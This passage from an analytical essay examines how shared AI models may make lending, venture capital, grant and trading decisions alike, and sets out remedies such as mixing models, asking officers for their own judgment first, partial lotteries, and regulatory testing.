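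The estimated gains are less certain than the bias. A company without investors has no investment return, so Lyonnet and Stern had to estimate one. Their records also do not show which founders wanted venture capital, and funds may have met founders and learned something that no survey recorded. The gap shrank but did not disappear when the comparison included only companies likely to seek venture capital.

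Using a model may make investors' choices worse, even if the model could have made better choices than they did in the past. Bonelli (2023), in *Data-driven Investors*, found that funds which adopted machine learning and similar tools shifted towards start-ups like those in historical data. They became better at avoiding failures among these start-ups, but less likely to back innovative companies that became rare, major successes.

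Bonelli measured resemblance by comparing the text of each start-up's business description with those of earlier start-ups in the same industry. According to HEC Paris' *How AI Skews VC Funding Away From Breakthroughs* (2025), he counted a company as a breakthrough if it reached the stock market or obtained highly cited patents. Funds that adopt AI might have wanted safer companies anyway, so he also used the arrival of Amazon's cloud computing service as a test. The service made software companies cheaper to start, which left some funds with many more applicants and a stronger reason to automate. The test is reasonable, but cheap computing may also have changed which kinds of start-up succeeded, which could account for part of the result.

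Bonelli's result and Lyonnet and Stern's can both be true because an unusual founder may propose a familiar kind of business. A model trained on thousands of past companies may correctly rate a woman from Lyon who plans a good accounting service, where a Paris fund would have overlooked her. But it has little relevant data if she proposes something nobody has tried. The studies also measured different things. Lyonnet and Stern tested how well an algorithm could rank companies, while Bonelli examined how real funds' investments changed when they adopted such tools.

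There is some direct evidence of the first effect. ECGI's *Breaking network barriers in the era of data driven venture capitalists* reports that funds using data technologies make about 20% more investments a year outside their usual networks, in places away from the main hubs and in industries beyond their speciality. These funds do not invest more overall. A fund can therefore search more widely for people while choosing from a narrower range of ideas.

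A fund would struggle to notice that its tool was making it miss major successes. Suppose that without the tool, 60% of its start-ups return nothing, 35% return twice the money and 5% return 40 times. With the tool, only 37% return nothing and 60% return twice the money, but the share returning 40 times falls to 3%. The average return drops from 2.7 times the money to 2.4, even though far fewer companies fail. A fund that backs twenty start-ups would have no major success 36% of the time without the tool and 54% of the time with it, so a decade without one could easily be bad luck. The fund would notice the fall in failures much sooner.

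The tools also affect which companies people get to judge. Saïd Business School's *Algorithms are deciding which startups get seen by venture capitalists* reports that Oxford researchers found fewer start-ups now receive a partner's direct attention. One of the researchers, Thomas Hellmann, calls AI systems a "gatekeeping infrastructure" between the start-ups that a fund finds and its partners. Such a fund could truthfully report that people make all its investments, even though its partners can't form impressions of founders they never meet. If the software filters out the strangest proposals, a partner's taste for them no longer matters.

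### Grants

Research funders have begun to filter applications in a similar way, though there is much less evidence on the results. *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés et al., 2024) describes a pilot at the "la Caixa" Foundation in Spain, in which an algorithm looked for immature proposals before expert review and suggested removing them. The foundation's aim of reducing the work of evaluation is sensible, but saving reviewers' time doesn't show whether the rejected projects would have succeeded.

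Grants are harder to learn from than loans. A bank eventually finds out whether a borrower repaid, and a fund finds out what its stake is worth, but a funder may wait twenty years to learn that an odd project in biology mattered. The quickest way to train a screening model is therefore to use reviewers' past scores. The model then learns what reviewers liked, including any dislike they had of unfamiliar work, and the results needed to correct it don't exist yet. A funder could at least send reviewers a random sample of the proposals the model flagged, without telling them about the flag, and count how many they wanted to fund. This would show where the model and the reviewers disagree, but it wouldn't reveal the mistakes they share.

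### Five applications to one model

Being able to try another bank has always protected the baker against a bad decision. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues studied what happens to this protection in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022). They use the term outcome homogenisation for the extent to which the same people get a bad result from every decision-maker.

Suppose five lenders each wrongly refuse 30% of sound businesses. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five refuse a particular sound business is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%, so only two or three in every 1,000 would be unable to borrow anywhere. If all five lenders use the same model and give it the same information, they refuse the same businesses, and 300 in every 1,000 would be unable to borrow. Bommasani and colleagues measure this effect by dividing the actual rate of universal refusal by the rate that independent errors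 would produce, which here gives about 123.

A regulator who checked the lenders one at a time would find no difference, because each refuses 30% of sound businesses in both cases.

Variety has a cost too, because weak businesses can also keep applying. If each lender wrongly accepts 10% of them, five independent lenders give a weak business a much better chance of finding one that makes a mistake:

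| How the lenders decide | Sound businesses that all five refuse | Weak businesses that at least one accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.24% | 41% |
| Three share one model, two share another with independent errors | 9% | 19% |
| All share one model | 30% | 10% |

If lenders approved more of the applicants they would otherwise refuse, they would have to charge everyone more to cover the extra bad loans. This may not be worthwhile for loans to small businesses such as bakeries if most refusals are correct. Backing more start-ups is usually worthwhile, because a fund can lose only what it put in and one success can cover the losses from many failures.

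Human lenders were never fully independent either. If five banks each wrongly refuse 30% of sound businesses, but give the same verdict on 30% of applicants because they rely on the same credit file and judge the rest independently, all five will refuse about 9% of sound businesses. A shared model that wrongly refused only 8% would leave fewer businesses without credit than the five banks. But the businesses it refused would have nowhere else to go, and if the model never changed, it might refuse the same ones every year.

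This can happen even when lenders use different products. In tests on standard datasets, Bommasani and colleagues found that separate models trained on the same data reliably failed the same people more often. Sharing a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that companies adapt to their own tasks, had mixed effects, depending on how it was adapted. Two banks that build their own models from the same credit records may therefore give the baker less of a second chance than two banks that start from one LLM but add what their own officers know about the town.

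## What would keep investment judgment diverse?

Adding loan officers' own knowledge to a shared LLM is one way to keep banks' judgments different. Other proposals vary the models, protect people's opinions from the AI's influence, or leave some choices to chance. A shared model can lead investors to make the same valuation mistakes and to sell suddenly on the same day. Most of these proposals address only one of these harms and may do nothing about the other.

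### Mixing models, roles and settings

Begin and colleagues tried three ways of making their ten AI traders less alike. They gave each copy of one model a different role, such as sceptic or subject expert. They varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. They also mixed Llama with Qwen, a model from another company.

| Ten traders | Error correlation | Effective number of judges | Correct answers |
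|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, same settings | 0.60 | 1.57 | 70.4% |
| Different temperatures | 0.45 | 1.99 | 66.0% |
| Different roles | 0.44 | 2.05 | 73.2% |
| Different models | 0.40 | about 2.2 | not reported |

Assigning roles seems to offer the most benefit for the effort, since it requires only a longer prompt. The fall in correlation is a more reliable finding than the rise in accuracy from 70.4% to 73.2%, which could be due to chance because the accuracy figures have margins of error of about four to six percentage points.

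The figure of 2.2 effective judges for mixed models is probably too high. The researchers found a correlation of 0.40 between two different models, but a market of five Llamas and five Qwens also contains pairs of identical models. Averaging over all 45 pairs, using the researchers' figures for each model, gives a correlation of about 0.49 and 1.9 effective judges. Reaching 2.2 would take ten models from ten developers.

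The temperature results show that low correlation isn't always useful. At a high temperature of 1.5, the correlation between copies fell to 0.21, but accuracy also fell, to 61.9%. Suppose investors who use a model make errors with a variance of 64 and a correlation of 0.7. If each investor adds an independent random amount to the model's valuation, also with a variance of 64, the correlation halves to 0.35 and the limit on the effective number of judges doubles from 1.4 to 2.9. Yet the squared error of a large crowd's average stays at 44.8, because averaging removes the added noise but not the shared mistake. A regulator who rewarded low correlation would therefore also reward investors for adding noise.

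Assigning different roles has a milder form of the same problem. A sceptic and an enthusiast who read the same annual report may disagree usefully about what it means, but neither has the local knowledge that the report leaves out, such as the school across from the bakery.

### Selling at the same moment

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulates the other harm. AI agents manage 5% of a market of 20 large American shares, with returns taken from real data for 1990 to 2022. Each agent forms opinions about the shares, then applies automatic rules meant to protect its client. Half of the agents cut the client's holdings when prices become too volatile. Three in ten halve the client's holdings after a loss of more than 15%.

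Kohli measured how far the agents' own trades pushed the market down over five days in the worst 1% of cases, which was roughly 1.4% to 2%, depending on the set of runs. Several changes to the system had very different effects on these falls:

| Change | Effect on the worst market-wide falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equal AI providers instead of one dominant one | none (margin of 5%) |
| Each sale spread over five days | −24% |
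| A cap on the agents' trading on heavy days | −35% |
| Different selling rules for different clients | −52% |
| Spread sales, cap and different rules together | −63% |

Adding providers didn't help because opinions about shares mostly move money from one company to another. An agent that favours the chip maker sells something else to buy it, so even a million agents with the same opinion hardly move the market as a whole. The market falls when the agents all switch from shares to cash. The protective rules cause that switch, and agents from all ten providers apply the same rules to the same measure of volatility. Portfolio insurance worked in much the same way in 1987.

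The best remedy depends on the rule the agents follow. When every agent had a volatility limit, giving clients different limits and different ways of measuring volatility cut the worst falls by 65%. When every agent sold after losses, varying the thresholds had no clear effect, but spreading each sale over five days cut the falls by about a third.

These changes seem to cost clients little. With all three in place, clients' results, after adjusting for risk and trading costs, were 0.36 percentage points a year better in the main comparison. Across 14 variations of the simulation, the effect ranged from a loss of 1.03 points to a gain of 2.73, and none of these figures was distinguishable from zero. The cap alone limited trading on about one day in seven, but with the other two changes it did so on fewer than one day in a hundred.

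Kohli's result is compatible with the case for varied models because the simulation is about synchronised sales and can't test whether variety makes prices more accurate. Its agents' opinions are random by design and contain no information about what any company is worth. Begin and colleagues' experiment is about accuracy, and its traders had right answers to find, but no automatic rule could force them all to sell.

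Varied models helped in Kohli's simulation when one provider failed. After five days of falsely pessimistic opinions from a provider with 80% of clients, the market was down by as much as 1.05%, compared with 0.19% when the provider had only 10% of clients. But when false news reached every provider, having ten of them made no difference.

Kohli also recommends model diversity to reduce crowding, which occurs when many clients buy the same shares. Among agents with strong opinions, however, ten equal providers reduced crowding by only 5%, with a margin of error of three percentage points. Advice that depended more on the individual client reduced crowding by 15% but made market-wide selling 17% worse.

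*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) is less reassuring about spreading out sales. In its simulated market, 200 LLM agents reacting to the same headline caused a crash in about 90% of runs. When each agent split its sale into two orders, the market crashed in 13% to 17% of runs, and with four orders it never crashed. But larger numbers of agents could still cause a crash. When agents made decisions at different intervals, 400 of them crashed the market in 13% of runs and 600 in 97%. Spreading out sales therefore raises the number of AI traders it takes to crash the market, but the protection may disappear as more people use them.

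### Asking the person first

A loan officer who sees a model's estimate before forming her own may not be able to tell which doubts she would have had without it. The bank could have her record how likely she thinks the borrower is to repay before showing her the model's estimate. This would address the loss of human knowledge but not the risk of sudden selling.

Most experiments on when to show people advice come from outside finance. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) gave 199 people a nutrition task with an AI adviser that was sometimes wrong. Some designs made people think before accepting the advice, including one that asked for their own answer first. People followed wrong advice less often with these designs, but they also liked them less.

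In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays with help from an AI. Those who gave a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. Writing an opinion down first seems to protect it, but also to make people keep their opinion when it is wrong. Answering first did not make the work take longer.

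A bank can partly avoid this by storing the officer's figure and the model's separately and weighting each by its accuracy on past loans, instead of asking the officer to combine them. The bank could also check whether her opinion adds anything by counting how often she was right when she and the model disagreed. An officer who knows the bank will check has less reason to copy the model. But the bank will learn only about loans it made, and it may need years of them.

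An individual investor can do much the same by writing down a valuation of the chip maker before opening a chatbot. This takes little effort, but most people who ask a chatbot about a share probably have no valuation to write down.

### Leaving room for local knowledge

In the experiment with suppliers, a slider for adjusting the machine's credit recommendations helped most with customers who had little public information available about them. A bank could therefore leave decisions about such customers to its officers. It might let each officer overrule the model on five of every hundred applications, so that she saves her overrides for businesses she knows well. She would then have some money to lend, which in Stein's theory gives her a reason to keep visiting those businesses.

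AI could also free officers to make more visits. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, collected case studies from banks and insurers in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). In one, a global bank's AI tool roughly halved the time that corporate relationship managers spent preparing for meetings, and they had about three times as much dialogue with clients as before. If some of that dialogue takes place at clients' businesses, the bank may gain local knowledge by using AI. But the case study doesn't report what the managers learned, and managers who arrive with proposals written by AI may mostly be selling.

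Paying people directly for information is harder, because a buyer can't judge a fact without hearing it, and may already know it. Prediction markets offer a partial answer. Under the pricing rule that Begin and colleagues used, a trader who raises the price of an outcome from p to q earns

b × ln(q/p)

if the outcome happens, where b is an amount that the market's sponsor chooses. Suppose a chip maker sets b at $10,000 and asks whether its new factory will open on time. The price starts at 0.50. An engineer has good reason to think that the true chance is 75%, and moves the price there. She gains about $4,050 if the factory opens on time and loses about $6,930 if it doesn't, so on average she makes about $1,300. The next trader, who has the same information, finds the price already at 0.75 and has nothing to gain. So a thousand copies of one model would collect only one reward between them.

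The sponsor can't lose more than b × ln 2, or about $6,930, however many people trade. That is trivial for an $8 billion factory but far too much for an $80,000 loan that earns the bank $2,400 in its first year. Traders also get paid only when the outcome is known, and an engineer who bet that a project would be delayed would have a reason to delay it.

### Drawing lots

Some research funders leave part of the choice to chance. In a partial lottery, reviewers remove the proposals that are not good enough, and the funder picks the winners at random from the rest. New Zealand's Health Research Council introduced this for a small class of exploratory grants in 2013, and the British Academy began a trial for its small research grants in 2022. In a survey of New Zealand applicants, Liu and colleagues (2020) found that 63% accepted a lottery for the exploratory grants, but only 40% accepted one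 for other grants.

The objection to a draw is that better proposals deserve the money, and a draw ignores what the reviewers know. The loss depends on how well reviewers can rank proposals of similar quality. Suppose 30 proposals are left for ten grants. The reviewers' ten favourites would each succeed 12% of the time, and the other 20 would each succeed 9% of the time. Funding the favourites produces 1.2 successes on average, and a draw produces 1.0, so the funder loses an average of one success every five rounds by using a draw. If the reviewers can't tell these proposals apart, the draw loses no successes and reduces the time they spend debating.

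In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024), Jain, Creel and Wilson extend the case for random allocation to decisions made by models. They argue that several people can each have a claim to a scarce good, and that always giving it to the highest scorer ignores the other claims. A draw can be weighted towards people with stronger claims. This answers the objection from merit fairly well when scores are uncertain, because a tiny difference in predicted success is a poor reason for one person to get everything. The argument from claims suits public grants better than venture capital, since founders don't usually have a claim to a fund's money.

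Randomising also matters more when decision-makers share a model. If three funders rank proposals with the same model, a proposal just below the cutoff fails at all three. If each funder instead gives it a one-in-three chance in a separate draw, it has a 70% chance of winning at least one grant. Lending is different if the lenders have enough money for everyone near the cutoff. If five lenders each approve half of these applicants at random, 97% of those who apply to all five will get at least one approval, which is hardly different from lowering the cutoff.

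The best reason for a lender to randomise some loans is to learn how often the applicants its model would refuse actually default. Suppose 6% of the weakest businesses that a bank accepts will default, and the model predicts 10% for those it narrowly refuses. The bank picks 200 of the narrowly refused businesses at random and lends to them. If that prediction is right, about 20 will default, compared with 12 among 200 of the weakest businesses it accepts. If the bank loses $40,000 on each default, the eight extra defaults cost $320,000. If only ten default, the bank has been refusing safer customers than some of those it accepted. A large bank can afford this test, but a small one may not make 200 loans in a year.

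Randomising trades is a worse idea. When Kohli added random noise to the agents' opinions, clients traded far more. At the highest level of noise, they lost 2.26 percentage points a year, and the worst market-wide falls became 12% deeper.

### Rules in force and rules under discussion

Existing rules mostly deal with falling prices. American exchanges pause all share trading when the market drops 7% in a day, and pause trading in a single share if its price leaves a band around its recent average. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* tested such a band, and it never paused trading in 300 runs. The agents sold over about four minutes, so the five-minute average that sets the band fell along with the price.

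Central bankers are considering stronger measures. In *Agents of change*, a speech on June 30, Breeden (2026) asked whether markets need something like a kill switch that would limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a collapse. She raised this as a research question and did not propose a rule. She also asked whether agents' goals could include public policy objectives, and doubted that a person could realistically check everything an agent does. The speech marked a change of tone for the Bank of England, which Euronext reports had insisted for years that existing frameworks were enough.

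A kill switch that stops every AI agent could limit a sudden sell-off, but it would not correct a valuation error that the agents share. It would also stop any agents that had begun to buy because prices had fallen too far.

The Bank of England's simulations may reveal more about shared judgment. In April, after a parliamentary committee accused it of waiting to see what happened, the Bank told lawmakers it was already running tests focused on herding, Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports. It is also working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) compares LLM portfolio managers with ones that follow fixed rules, and studies what makes their decisions more or less alike. The project was still under way in June. Because it examines how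 agents divide money between investments, as well as how they react to a crash, it could supply evidence on both harms.

The FSB has gone furthest towards common guidance, but its guidance isn't binding. It published a draft of 12 practices on June 10, 2026 and a final version on October 15, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). The practices cover areas including governance, data quality, testing and human oversight. The draft lists "market correlations" among four AI-related weaknesses that could threaten financial stability. Yet none of the 12 practices involves finding out whether a firm's rivals rely on the same model, so a bank could follow them all and still reject exactly the same borrowers as its competitors. The closest is the practice on outside suppliers, which covers managing dependence on AI providers and considering concentration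 in the supply chain.

The FSB did not set out to prevent that. In its June announcement, the FSB (2026) said that the practices were not meant to influence firms' decisions to adopt a particular AI technology. The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026), an industry group, asked that neither the practices nor the case studies become prescriptive rules.

According to PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Risk Catches Eye of Financial Stability Board* (2026), the draft also suggests treating AI agents as "synthetic employees" and adapting staff controls to them. That may help a bank supervise its own agents, but rival banks can all use the same model, which they couldn't do with a human loan officer.

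Begin and colleagues suggest that trading platforms consider disclosing which models their traders use. The value of this disclosure depends on which harm the regulator wants to prevent. In 240 simulated markets, Kohli found that concentration among AI providers did not help forecast market-wide selling, while an index based on the agents' total trades, the market's volatility and how far trades move prices explained 56% of the variation. A regulator worried about crashes therefore needs the total trades more than the names of models. Kohli also describes how platforms could add up their clients' trades and include some random noise, so that the regulator sees the total without seeing any individual client's trades.

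In lending, regulators could start by finding out which models lenders use. If five lenders use the same model, a regulator can look for businesses that all five refuse. But lenders using different models may also refuse the same businesses, since Kim and colleagues found that two models from different companies gave almost identical wrong answers. A better check would be to send the same thousand invented applications to every lender's system and count how many are rejected by all of them. This would cost little, and lenders would not have to reveal how their models work.

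The diversity of investment judgment may depend more on what clients tell a model than on how many companies sell one. Kohli cites figures that put one provider's share of chatbot use at 80.5% in September 2026. On Kohli's assumptions, all the clients in such a market together hold about as many independent opinions as two people. Competition policy could stop one company from supplying most of the advice, but even perfect competition between providers would raise that number only to 3.5, because the models agree so much. If the share of each opinion that comes from the client's own circumstances rose from 40% to 80%, the same formula gives about six, even if the dominant provider kept its share. The 40% is an assumption.

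Open models, which anyone can download and change, help keep investment judgment diverse mainly because a bank can train one on its own officers' notes without showing them to a supplier. If a thousand investors download the same open model and leave it unchanged, they still have a monoculture, even though each runs a separate copy.

### When a worse judge is worth keeping

One objection to all these remedies is that models are often more accurate than the people they replace, so keeping those people means accepting worse decisions. Variety among models has a drawback too, since prices reacted more slowly to earnings news that the models interpreted differently. Whether these remedies improve decisions depends on both the size and the similarity of the errors, as the break-even comparison between crowds and models showed.

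Consider a loan officer whose typical error is 20 and a model whose typical error is 8. Her opinion deserves some weight if the correlation between their errors is below 8/20, or 0.4. If the correlation is 0.2, the best weight for her opinion is 8%, which lowers the squared error from 64 to 61.4. Giving her equal weight would raise it to 132. A 4% improvement will seldom cover her salary, so a bank gains little by averaging her opinion into every decision. It gains more by letting her intervene on the few loans where she has information that the model lacks.

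Keeping people involved also insures against a flaw in the model that nobody has found yet. At the lender in the car loan experiment, the algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit than those made by staff, so leaving a random tenth of loans to staff would have cost about 0.9% of profit. In return, the lender could have checked the model against loans it did not choose, and kept employees who still knew how to assess a borrower. If a hidden flaw would reduce the profit on the model's loans by a tenth, and the comparison would reveal it a year sooner, leaving those loans to staff is worthwhile when the chance of such a flaw in any year is above about one in ten. If the flaw would halve the profit, the threshold falls to about one in fifty.

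Car loans are one of the weaker cases for this insurance, because the lender soon learns which borrowers can't pay and can correct the model. The insurance is worth more for grants, chip factories and young companies, where a shared mistake can last a decade before anyone sees the results.

Human investors are worth keeping only if their judgments differ from the model's and from one another's. The French venture funds in Lyonnet and Stern's study overrated the same kinds of founder long before they shared any software. A fund that kept ten partners who all favored those founders would get little variety for the ten salaries it paid. It might do better with a model and one partner who has spent twenty years in a different industry.
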